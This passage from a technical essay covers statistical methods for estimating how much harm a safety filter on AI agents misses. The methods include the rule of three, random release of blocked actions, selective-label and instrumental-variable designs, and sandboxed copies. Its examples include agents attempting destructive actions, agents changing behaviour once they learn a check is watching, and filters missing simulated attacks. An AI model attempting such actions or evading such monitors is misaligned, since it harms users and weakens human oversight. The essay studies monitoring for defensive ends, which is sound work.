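If an evaluator reviews every block and finds no dangerous attempts, the agent's true attempt rate may still be above zero. If the agent makes a dangerous attempt in a share $p$ of sessions, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 sessions without an attempt, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

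Some published intervals are slightly wider than the rule of three gives. *CertClaim* (2026), which tests ways of checking which model a coding service is really running, reports an interval of 0% to 8.4% for a method with no false alarms in 42 trials, and 0% to 4.3% for one with none in 84. The rule of three gives upper limits of 7.1% and 3.6%. The published limits are higher because they leave 2.5% of the probability above the upper limit instead of 5%, which changes the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

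Seeing no blocked attempts is weaker evidence than seeing no attempts at all, because the filter may miss some. If it misses a share $m$ of attempts, the upper limit on the attempt rate rises from $3/n$ to $3/[n(1-m)]$, or about $3.6/n$ at a miss rate of 17%. For 1,000 sessions, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.36%. The sessions must also be independent and similar to those the evaluator wants to know about. A thousand sessions on the same few tasks may contain little more information than a few dozen varied ones.

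Even a low limit can allow many attempts when the agent is widely used. At a limit of 0.36%, up to 3,600 sessions in every million could include a dangerous attempt. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3.6 million sessions without a blocked attempt.

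## What is gained by letting some flagged actions through at random?

A company can let a small random share of flagged actions run and record the results. In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe did this with card payments.

### Stripe's 5%

Stripe's model gives every payment a fraud score, and in Manapat's example the company blocks payments that score above 50. Cardholders can't dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe doesn't find out which blocked payments were fraudulent. The simplest remedy is to give each payment that would be blocked a 5% chance of going through. Manapat illustrates this with a million made-up payments.

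| Score | Payments | Ran | Fraud among those that ran | Estimated fraud in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, so it gets the inverse-propensity weight $1/p$ from earlier, 20, which is defined now that $p$ is above zero. The 4,000 frauds among the released payments therefore represent 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds that the model missed gives a total of 90,000. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it flags, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89, and its miss rate is 0.11. Without the releases, Stripe would know that it had missed 10,000 frauds, but not whether those were a tenth of all fraud or nearly all of it.

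Releases also help with training. Manapat describes a replacement model, built a year later with the same method, that did much worse because its training data lacked the payments its predecessor had blocked. Manapat explains in the abstract for another talk with the same title that a model trained on the remaining payments becomes biased towards the kinds of fraud the old one missed.

### The release curve and the log

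A payment that scores 51 may well be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Releasing both at the same rate spends money on payments Stripe can already classify with confidence. Manapat therefore lowers the release probability as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. He imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, most of which should go on payments near the threshold.

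The weights now differ from payment to payment, so the system has to log each payment's score, release probability, original decision and actual decision. It should record the release probability at the time, because nobody can reconstruct it later if the curve has changed. Manapat's small example looks like this.

| Score | Release probability | Original decision | Actual decision | Outcome | Weight |
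|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | Block | Block | Unknown | None |
| 65 | 0.2 | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Block | Allow | Legitimate | 4 |

The payments above 50 that ran have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of it, so about 56% of what the model blocks is fraud. The fraud in the table has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Raising the threshold to 62 would leave recall at 0.83 and remove the false blocks. We can use the same log to assess any number of other thresholds or models, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that ran.

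Stripe also has to wait for outcomes because cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, so Manapat leaves a gap of 60 days. Similarly, an agent's deletion of a backup might go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

Very low release probabilities make estimates unstable. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's running estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Douglas and colleagues give a condition under which including an action is guaranteed to reduce the total error. For a filter, the condition is roughly that the evaluator should expect at least one harmful release of that kind. At a release probability of one in 10,000, that would take about 10,000 harmful proposals with the same score.

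### Fifty blocked actions

In the running example, the filter blocks 1,000 of an agent's 100,000 proposals, and 200 of those would have done harm. If it releases 5% of them, about 50 run and about 10 do harm. Multiplying by 20 gives the correct estimate of 200 on average, with a standard error of

$$20 \times \sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 62.$$

The evaluator can reduce this to about 55 by multiplying the harmful share of the released actions by 1,000, the exact number of blocked actions in the log. If 10 of the 50 do harm, the agent's total harm rate without the filter is between about 0.21% and 0.43%, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.1% and 1.1%. Unlike the slope limit, this method requires no assumption about how harm changes with the score.

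A more precise estimate requires letting more harmful actions through. Halving the standard error from 62 to 31 would mean releasing about 17% of the blocked actions, about 35 of which would do harm. For the second agent, with 10,000 blocked proposals, 5,000 of them harmful, a 5% release would be enough to show which agent is more dangerous, but it would also let through about 250 harmful actions, five times as many as the filter misses by accident.

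### Single actions and whole sessions

Manapat warns that the method needs independent cases, which card payments aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being let through, the payment would get through about 40% of the time. He recommends making one random decision for the whole payment session, so that either every attempt goes through or none does.

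For an agent, whether the filter releases one command or the rest of the session also determines which harm is estimated. Take 300 sessions in which the agent tried to delete shared branches in the first of three repositories. A 5% release affects 15 of them. If the filter releases only the first blocked command, each of the 15 sessions loses four branches, and the weighted total is 15 × 4 × 20 = 1,200, which is the harm of a single miss. If the filter stays silent for the rest of the session, the agent goes on to the other two repositories and the weighted total is 3,600, which is the harm when the filter is silently absent.

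The filter can wait until it first flags an action to make the random decision, since it has not affected the session before then. Deciding separately for each flagged action would work badly here, because the chance of releasing all three deletions would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

A flagged command that is let through has to return its normal output. If the agent learns that a check flagged the command and let it through, it may become more careful, and the session no longer shows what would have happened without the filter.

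### The best release probabilities

Suppose the company sets a limit $B$ on the expected cost of its releases. Let $p_i$ be the release probability of blocked action $i$, $Y_i$ the harm it would do, and $c_i$ the expected cost of letting it run. The weighted estimate of total harm counts $Y_i/p_i$ if the action runs and nothing if it doesn't. Its variance is

$$\sum_i Y_i^2\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right).$$

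The company doesn't know $Y_i$ beforehand, so it uses $v_i$, the average of $Y_i^2$ for actions of that kind. It then has to minimise $\sum_i v_i/p_i$ while keeping $\sum_i c_i p_i = B$. At the best solution, an extra dollar of risk reduces the variance by the same amount wherever the company spends it. That means $v_i/p_i^2$ is the same multiple of $c_i$ for every action, which gives

$$p_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{v_i/c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{v_j c_j}}.$$

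*Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (2021) derives a rule of the same form for choosing whom to include in an experiment when some people cost more than others, and compares it to classical survey theory. If the formula gives a probability above 1, the paper sets it to 1 and recalculates the others. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) tested a similar square-root rule for choosing training examples that differ in cost, using 3,000 synthetic data points. The rule reached a given accuracy at the lowest total cost, although a rule that ignored cost needed fewer steps.

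Suppose harm is either 0 or 1, an action does harm with probability $\mu$, and the budget limits the number of harmful releases. Then $v_i$ and $c_i$ both equal $\mu$, so their ratio is 1 and the best curve is flat. Under these assumptions, Stripe's original 5% release rate for everything is the best choice.

The falling curve becomes worthwhile when the evaluator also uses predictions. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine a cheap rating of every case with an expensive one for a random sample. For a filter, the cheap rating $g_i$ is the predicted harm and the expensive one is running the action. The estimate of total harm from the blocked actions is

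$$\sum_i \left[g_i + \frac{Z_i}{p_i}(Y_i-g_i)\right],$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 if the action ran and 0 otherwise. It is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the released actions correct them. The variance now depends on the prediction errors. If the predictions are right on average for each kind of action, $v_i = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the best release probability is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\mu}$. That is 0.95 at a 10% chance of harm, 0.71 at 50% and 0.10 at 99%, so the curve falls slowly at first and steeply near certainty. Manapat says the real curve was much flatter than the one on his slide.

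In the running example, suppose 800 of the blocked actions each have a 5% chance of doing harm and the other 200 each have an 80% chance. Each of the three designs below lets through about 10 harmful actions.

| Design | Release probabilities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no predictions | 5% and 5% | 62 |
| Flat, with predictions | 5% and 5% | 36 |
| Falling curve, with predictions | 8.8% and 4.1% | 34 |

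Nearly all the improvement comes from the predictions rather than the curve, assuming the predictions are good. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is better to ignore a prediction if its mean squared error is larger than the variance of the outcome.

### Safe data collection

Other researchers first limit how much worse the system may perform while it collects data. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) require the expected reward to stay above a set fraction of the existing policy's. Companies often meet this requirement by following the existing policy most of the time and choosing at random otherwise, which Zhu and Kveton show can waste information. Their example has three actions, which for a filter could be allowing a command, asking the user and blocking the command.

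| | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Mixed with random choice | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Zhu and Kveton's method | 26% | 26% | 48% |

Both new policies keep at least 80% of the existing expected reward, whatever the rewards are. The second policy takes a fifth off every probability and gives it to the least likely options first. This gives it a higher minimum probability than the first policy, so its largest weight is 3.8 instead of 4.9. For a filter that only allows or blocks, simple mixing is already the best choice.

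*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) applies the idea to estimating the difference between a new policy and the current one. A company considering removing its filter needs this estimate. *SaVeR* (2024) extends safe data collection to tasks with many steps. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) proves that data collection can satisfy a safety constraint and still give an unbiased estimate with less variance than running the target policy.

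The limits in Zhu and Kveton's paper and in *SaVeR* apply to average performance. Zhu and Kveton also assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much one bad outcome can count. A filter that lets an agent delete a company's only customer database once in a thousand sessions might still have an excellent average on that scale.

### When the loss is large

The formula for release probabilities works badly when the evaluator wants to know the expected loss in money, because it favors releasing the actions that could lose the most. If an action has a probability $\mu$ of losing an amount $L$, then $v_i = \mu L^2$ and $c_i = \mu L$, so the best release probability is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. A larger loss raises the cost of releasing the action, $c_i$, but it raises the action's importance to the estimate, $v_i$, faster. An evaluator following the formula would release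 an action that could lose $10 million 100 times as often as one that could lose $1,000.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 blocked actions each have a 20% chance of losing $1,000, and the other ten each have a 20% chance of losing $10 million. The true expected loss is about $20.2 million. If the company accepts an expected loss of $100,000 from its releases, the formula gives each ordinary action a release probability of one in 20,000 and each severe one a probability of one in 200. There is about a 90% chance that nothing runs and about a 1% chance that the company loses $10 million. Even with this design, which is the best that the loss budget allows, the standard error is about $200 million, ten times the expected loss being estimated.

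Douglas and colleagues similarly prove that when the reward probabilities are known, the policy that gives the most precise estimate earns at least as much reward as the target policy. A streaming service would welcome this, but when the outcome is harm, the same theorem means that the most informative policy does at least as much harm as the unfiltered agent.

A company therefore needs a hard cap, such as never releasing an action that could cost more than $10,000. If it randomly releases 5% of the flagged actions below the cap, about 50 of the 990 ordinary actions run and cost about $10,000 in total. The estimated cost of all 990 is then $198,000, with a standard error of $61,000. The ten severe actions again have a propensity of zero, so overlap fails for them, and the company can say only that they would have cost between nothing and $100 million. The harm rate is much less affected,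 because ten actions with unknown outcomes in 100,000 proposals widen its range by just 0.01 percentage points.

The cap also has to work before the action runs, so someone has to judge severity separately from the filter's score.

### Tasting the apples

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the 1990s. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to work by Helmbold and colleagues, who imagined a packing plant where a learner tries to recognise bad apples by sight. The learner can check its judgement by tasting an apple, but it never finds out whether it was right to reject an apple it didn't taste. Spam filters have the same one-sided feedback if nobody looks in the spam folder.

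*Apple Tasting* (2023) formalizes the problem as one in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a safety filter, predicting 1 means judging an action safe and letting it run. The learner succeeds if the amount by which its mistake rate exceeds that of the best available rule shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

STAP, one of Helmbold's algorithms, tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise reject. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapted it to a system that decides when to check an adviser that is easy to consult but unreliable. The paper used a separate sampling scheme for each action the adviser suggested, because some were much more common than others. A company could similarly sample file deletions and network uploads separately, so that the more common kind doesn't dominate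 the sample.

Learning a good rule does not require randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any set of rules that can be learned with full feedback in the easiest version of the problem can also be learned by a deterministic algorithm that gets feedback only on the apples it tastes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses the order of the cases. An evaluator still needs random release to estimate a harm rate, because actions that an algorithm picks for being instructive are not a fair sample of the rest. The theory also gives every mistake equal weight, although some mistakes, such as letting an agent delete a database, do far more harm than others.

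How long to keep sampling depends on how much the future matters. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) considers a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, it should start lenient, become stricter as evidence accumulates, and stop lending for good if the results are poor enough. If it cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of lending. Wei assumes that the repayment rate never changes, but an agent's developers may replace the model every few months, which is a reason to start sampling again.

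A filter that learns from its own data can also keep blocking an action that is safe enough to allow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that update their risk estimates as an agent explores. Suppose the limit is a 20% risk, and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% when it is really 12%. A cautious filter blocks the action and collects no more data on it, so the estimate may never narrow. An optimistic filter allows the action and collects that data, but it also lets some dangerous actions through.

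### Running the action on a copy

When releasing a blocked command is unacceptable, the company can run it on an isolated copy of the system. Unlike random release, the company can do this for every blocked action, but it only shows what the command does to the copy, which may not represent the real system well.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a test database to study actions that become unsafe because something changes after the agent last looked, such as when an approval is withdrawn. The study saved 3,456 proposals from three small language models and replayed each one with no guard and with several guards. Without a guard, 39.3% of the decisions resulted in an unsafe change. A guard that blocked any action whose record had changed since the agent read it prevented all of these, but it also blocked a safe action in another 31.5% of cases. A guard that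 checked only the facts the action depended on made neither mistake, but it missed all five kinds of hazard that its rules didn't cover.

The researchers saved the proposals, so they could see what each one did with and without the guard. Random release shows only one of these two outcomes for any action. As with planted commands, the 39.3% depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose.

A copy can also contain an agent that somebody is using for an attack. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a router moved such an agent to a duplicate of its target. On tasks where the agent had succeeded without this defence, it succeeded against the duplicate in 10 of 15 cases in one arrangement and 17 of 20 in another, while the real system stayed intact. The defender learned that the successful attacks would probably have worked on the real system. The failures are harder to interpret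 because they could be due to chance or to some difference between the duplicate and the real system.

Copying is becoming efficient enough to do routinely. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on the database service Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches, or working copies, as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) argues that an agent must be able to create a copy in under a millisecond, and that discarding a copy must also stop every process the agent started in it.

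The main limitation is effects outside the copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return an agent's workspace to an earlier state, but it can't undo a change to a remote database without help from the service that runs it. *TomasuLLM* (2026) keeps file changes in a private layer until they are approved, and blocks network messages that it can't hold back. An evaluator could use such a system to see which files a deletion would destroy, but would see only another blocked action if they used it on Claude's attempt to publish the report on a public site.

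### Releasing only what can be undone

A company could also restrict random release to actions it can reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action exactly cancels its effect on the world, and irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. The company can easily erase the agent's memory of the action by cutting the session's text back to an earlier point.

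It is harder to tell which actions are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes. Their labels differed from those implied by the tools' own descriptions for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those ratings matched Waghmare and Sufi's. In experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether somebody had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. For example, restoring a file an hour later could overwrite work someone else had done in the meantime.

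This design identifies the harm from reversible blocked actions only. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 blocked actions are reversible, and that 10% of those and 35% of the other 400 are harmful. A 5% release runs about 30 reversible actions, three of them harmful, which gives an estimate of 60 harmful actions among the 600. If the evaluator assumed that the other 400 were harmful at the same rate, the estimated total harm rate would be 0.2%, but the true rate is 0.3%. Treating the harm from the other 400 as unknown gives a range of 0.16% to 0.56% before sampling error, which is less than half as wide as the worst-case range.

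### Different ways of saying no

A filter can also randomize its response without letting a dangerous action run, for example by choosing between a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a question to the user. Comparing what the agent does next shows the effect of each response, but not what the blocked action would have done.

In the LeanGuard experiment, Sankar and colleagues also counted how often an agent met the missing requirement and then successfully repeated the call. This happened for 5.5% of denied actions after a refusal without an explanation and 9.1% after a refusal with one.

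Zheng and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the message after blocking an action that had become unsafe.

| What the agent learned | Share that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The record had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record had changed, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

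Each row covers the same 1,839 blocked actions. The drop suggests that most of the repeated attempts came from missing or misunderstood information, since an agent determined to carry out the action would have had less reason to stop. Results like these could help an evaluator tell an honest mistake from a more persistent attempt.

### Causing harm to measure it

The obvious ethical objection to random release is that the company deliberately allows an action it expects to hurt someone, rather than missing it by accident. The person who loses the files may not be its customer and probably never agreed to take part in an experiment. Douglas and colleagues write that experimentation in medicine, advertising and recommendation can be "costly or unethical", and give this as a reason for using existing data where possible.

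Defenders of random release can reply that refusing to experiment also leads to harm. A company that doesn't know its filter's miss rate may rely on the filter too much, or remove it because the logs look clean. Some blocked actions are harmless, and blocking them can prevent useful work. In the running example, the release adds about 10 harmful actions to the 100 that already get through. If those 10 cause only small losses that the company can repay in full, and the people affected have agreed to the arrangement, the case for release is reasonable.

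The company can also plan to stop releasing blocked actions as soon as it knows whether to keep the filter. Suppose it would keep the filter if the second agent's harm rate without it were above 2%. Releasing 5% of the 10,000 blocked actions would allow about 250 harmful ones, but the company could start by releasing just 20, chosen at random. If ten of those did harm, the harmful share of all the blocked actions would be between about 30% and 70%, and the agent's total harm rate would be at least 3%. The company would then have enough evidence to keep the filter after allowing ten harmful actions instead of about 250.

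This reply is much weaker when the harm is irreparable. A card holder can recover the money from a fraudulent payment, but a researcher can't recover a dataset after the agent deletes the only copy, however small the chance of release was. For such actions, the company should run the action in a copy of the environment or accept wider bounds on its estimate.

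## Can differences in strictness replace deliberate randomness?

Releasing flagged actions at random means choosing to cause some harm. A company that refuses to do so may still have useful data, because its checks are rarely equally strict everywhere. One reviewer approves a command that another would refuse, and last month's filter may have allowed something this month's filter blocks. Researchers who study bail have used such differences for years.

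A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. Court records show this only for defendants whom judges did release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies such data, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be seen. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the system that the evaluators hope to improve. A safety filter's log has the same defect, since it shows outcomes only for the actions that the filter allowed.

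### Lenient and strict judges

In many courts the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random, so lenient and strict judges get similar caseloads. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method they call contraction. Suppose that each judge hears 1,000 cases. The most lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 120 reoffend, and a stricter judge releases 700, of whom 80 reoffend. To find out whether an algorithm would choose better than the stricter judge, an evaluator would:

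1. Take only the lenient judge's cases, because they have the most known outcomes.
2. Rank the 900 released defendants by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest scores. The lenient judge has already detained 100, so this brings the total to 300, the same as the stricter judge.
4. Count how many of the remaining 700 reoffended.

If the answer is 55, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge by 25 offences, and every outcome in the comparison really happened. But the algorithm might have released some of the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, so the result describes the lenient judge and the algorithm working one after the other, rather than the algorithm alone.

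*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail in New York City. In its policy simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Simulating the release of people whom the judges detained requires predicting outcomes that nobody saw. Contraction avoids this because it only removes people from the released group.

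Contraction starts from the most lenient judge's release rate and works down, but an unfiltered agent is like a judge who releases everybody. The method suits a company that wants to test a stricter filter on a lenient filter's log. To learn about the unfiltered agent, evaluators have to go in the other direction and examine what happens when a lenient check allows actions that a strict one would block.

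### A strict filter and a lenient one

In the running example, the filter blocks 1,000 of 100,000 proposals, and 200 of the blocked proposals would have done harm. Suppose the company also has a more lenient version of the filter, assigns each session to one version at random, and collects 100,000 proposals under each. As before, we count each proposal separately and ignore what follows it.

| Version | Blocked | Ran | Harm in the log |
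|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100 |
| Lenient | 300 | 99,700 | 170 |

The lenient version runs 700 more actions and its log contains 70 more harmful ones, so the harm rate among the extra actions is

$$\frac{170-100}{99{,}700-99{,}000} = 10\%.$$

Economists call the filter version an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. The calculation is correct only if the assignment of versions is unrelated to the agent's task and the version affects harm only through the actions it allows.

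The lenient version must also never block an action that the strict one would allow. Suppose instead that the lenient version allows 900 file deletions that the strict one blocks, 10% of them harmful, but blocks 200 uploads that the strict one allows, 30% of them harmful. The lenient version then runs 700 more actions overall, but only 30 more harmful ones. The formula gives 30/700, or 4.3%, which is lower than the harm rate of either group.

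Even when all the conditions hold, the 10% applies only to the 700 actions on which the versions disagree. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* has the same restriction, since differences between judges identify effects only for defendants near the margin of release. In the example, 130 of the 300 actions that both versions block are harmful (43%), but this can't be inferred from either log.

The evaluator can still combine what was seen with worst-case bounds for the rest. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, do this for any number of reviewers. Each reviewer $z$ gives a lower and an upper bound on the harm rate. If the cases were assigned at random, the true rate $h$ must lie within all of these ranges, so

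$$\max_z \Pr(\text{ran, harmful} \mid z) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min_z\big[\Pr(\text{ran, harmful} \mid z) + \Pr(\text{blocked} \mid z)\big].$$

The strict version alone gives a range of 0.1% to 1.1%. The lenient version gives 0.17% to 0.47%, which lies inside the strict range, so it is also the combined range. These bounds stay valid when reviewers disagree in both directions.

Chen, Li and Mao also show that an exact figure for all cases requires a further assumption. After accounting for the recorded features, the amount by which reviewers differ on a case must be unrelated to how likely it is to turn out badly. This holds, for example, if the records contain everything that helps to predict the outcome. Filters violate this assumption by design, because they all allow the obviously harmless actions and block the obviously dangerous ones. If we applied it to the whole log, we would estimate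 that 10% of all proposals are harmful, more than 20 times the upper bound. If we applied it only to the 1,000 actions that the strict version blocks, we would estimate 100 harmful ones instead of 200.

The paper calls the assumption very strong and often implausible. Its experiments compared both approaches on 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes, hiding some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. A classifier trained with the bounds predicted better than one trained with the exact formula, even where the assumption was true, perhaps because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another.

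### Cases that every reviewer blocks

Some defendants are never released before trial, whichever judge they get. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They propose trusting the experts in such cases. They fit a model of the experts' decisions, find the cases where it gives almost no chance of the outcome being seen (below 5% in their experiments), and record the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome.

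They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate. With the real data it made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff rejected few calls that consistently. The researchers then altered the data so that the consistent rejections were correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the rejected ones, and tests on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

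For the safety filter, trusting the unanimous blocks means counting all 300 actions as harmful, which gives the upper bound of 0.47%. That is reasonable as a cautious working figure, but its accuracy as an estimate depends on the reviewers being independent experts. Two versions of one classifier probably learned from much the same examples and could easily share the same false alarms. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave to future work the case where experts agree because they share a misconception.

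The largest losses are also likely to be among the unanimous blocks. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates how low or high the average loss in the worst cases could be when some outcomes are missing. It also ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of learning it. A company could use this ranking to decide which blocked actions to investigate first, perhaps on a copy of the system.

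Some comparisons are possible without knowing any of these outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study which algorithms offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They get exact answers only by assuming that there is overlap and that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones with the same recorded attributes. Without those assumptions, they get a range. But they point out that anyone comparing two algorithms must use the same guess about the missing outcomes for both.

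This matters for a company choosing between no filter and a minimal one that blocks only 100 of the 300 actions. The minimal filter can't let through more harm than no filter, whatever the actions would do, because the 200 it allows would also run with no filter. So the company can rank the two even though their harm rate ranges overlap (0.17% to 0.47% with no filter, 0.17% to 0.37% with the minimal one).

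### Either side of a threshold

A filter with a fixed threshold can treat nearly identical actions differently. A filter that blocks every action scoring above 50 allows one scoring 49.9 and blocks one scoring 50.1, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

Comparing cases just below and just above the blocking threshold adds little information about the harm done by the action itself, because the log already contains the harm rate just below the threshold. The comparison is more useful for measuring harm over the rest of the session. Sessions in which the agent's first borderline action scored just under 50 differ from those in which it scored just over 50 mainly in whether the filter stepped in. The difference in total harm between them therefore estimates the harm of a single miss, including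 everything the agent did afterwards, without anyone having to release a blocked action. Retries have to be left out because an agent that revises a refused command may produce one that scores slightly lower, and then the sessions on the two sides are no longer alike.

Real filters often use many features instead of a single score. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend the idea with what they call the approximate propensity score. For a case $x$, it is the share of nearby cases that would get a given decision, as the neighbourhood shrinks:

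$$p(x) = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\int_{B(x,\delta)} \text{allow}(x')\,dx'}{\int_{B(x,\delta)} dx'}.$$

Here $B(x,\delta)$ is a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$, and $\text{allow}(x')$ is 1 if the filter would let $x'$ run and 0 if not. The score is 1 deep inside the allowed region, 0 deep inside the blocked region, and ½ on a smooth boundary. In practice, the evaluator picks a small radius, draws random points within it around each logged case, runs the filter on them and records the share it allows. The evaluator then keeps only the cases whose share is strictly between 0 and 1, and regresses the outcome on the decision and the share.

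Narita and colleagues tested the method on a coupon offer at Mercari, an online marketplace. A model predicted how much the coupon would increase purchases by each new customer who had not yet bought anything, and the company offered it to the top 80%. Customers who got the offer spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, because the model tended to pick people who were unlikely to buy. Among customers near the cut-off, the offer raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the radius used to define "near". That group ranged from roughly 2,800 to 9,600 of the 89,486 customers. The estimate for the smallest radius was too noisy to rule out no effect.

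To apply this figure to all customers, Narita and colleagues have to assume that the coupon has the same effect on everybody. Without that assumption, the figure can only justify lowering the cut-off slightly. Assuming equal effects is unreasonable for a filter, because it would mean that the mass kill across two thousand pods would do no more damage than a borderline command. Evidence from borderline commands should therefore be applied only to other commands near the filter's cut-off.

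A small neighbourhood is also hard to define for shell commands, as distance was for the slope limit. If the filter is an AI model whose verdicts vary, the evaluator can more simply run the same version 100 times on the same logged input. If the filter allows the action 30 times, the propensity is about 0.3, and the action gets the usual weight of 1/0.3 if it ran. This gives the benefits of random release at no extra risk, but only for borderline actions.

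### Reviewers, versions and settings

Human reviewers on rotation are the closest equivalent to judges. If each approval request goes to whoever is free, the reviewers see similar requests, so stricter reviewers can be compared with more lenient ones. The comparison is unreliable if senior staff get the difficult cases or the night shift supervises different jobs. Testers in Anthropic's study became much more lenient as sessions went on, but fatigue is not a good substitute for rotation because in ordinary use the work also changes late in a long session.

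A company can run an old filter on a new filter's log, whereas nobody can have a second judge decide every case again under the same conditions. In the example, the company could run the strict version on the lenient version's log, find the 700 actions that only the strict version would have blocked, and read their outcomes directly. This gives a harm rate of 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Comparing the two logs' totals also gives 10%, but with a margin of nearly five points, because the totals include chance variation in the harm that neither version stops. The company therefore doesn't need random assignment for these 700 actions.

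Replaying verdicts also shows whether one version is consistently stricter than the other, and often neither will be. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen auto mode against simulated attacks. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of these attacks, as it did across the whole exercise, then roughly a quarter of the changed verdicts were on attacks that only the old version caught. Anthropic has also started showing the classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it. This information could reasonably make a filter stricter about some of these commands and more lenient about others.

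Comparing last month's harm with this month's is riskier, since a new filter may coincide with a new model or new customers. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe the same difficulty with risk assessments in criminal justice, where the tool's effect is hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms introduced around the same time.

Customer settings are the weakest source. A bank may forbid uploads because its agents handle account data, while a games studio allows them because little could go wrong. The difference in harm between the two would come from their different work at least as much as from their settings.

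With any of these sources, the agent may react to being refused, whereas a defendant's past record is fixed before the judge decides. After the first block, strict and lenient reviewers see different proposals, so their caseloads are no longer similar. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing, in each session, only the first action on which the reviewers would disagree. They can also compare whole sessions, but the result then includes the agent's reaction.

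### Auto mode and manual approval

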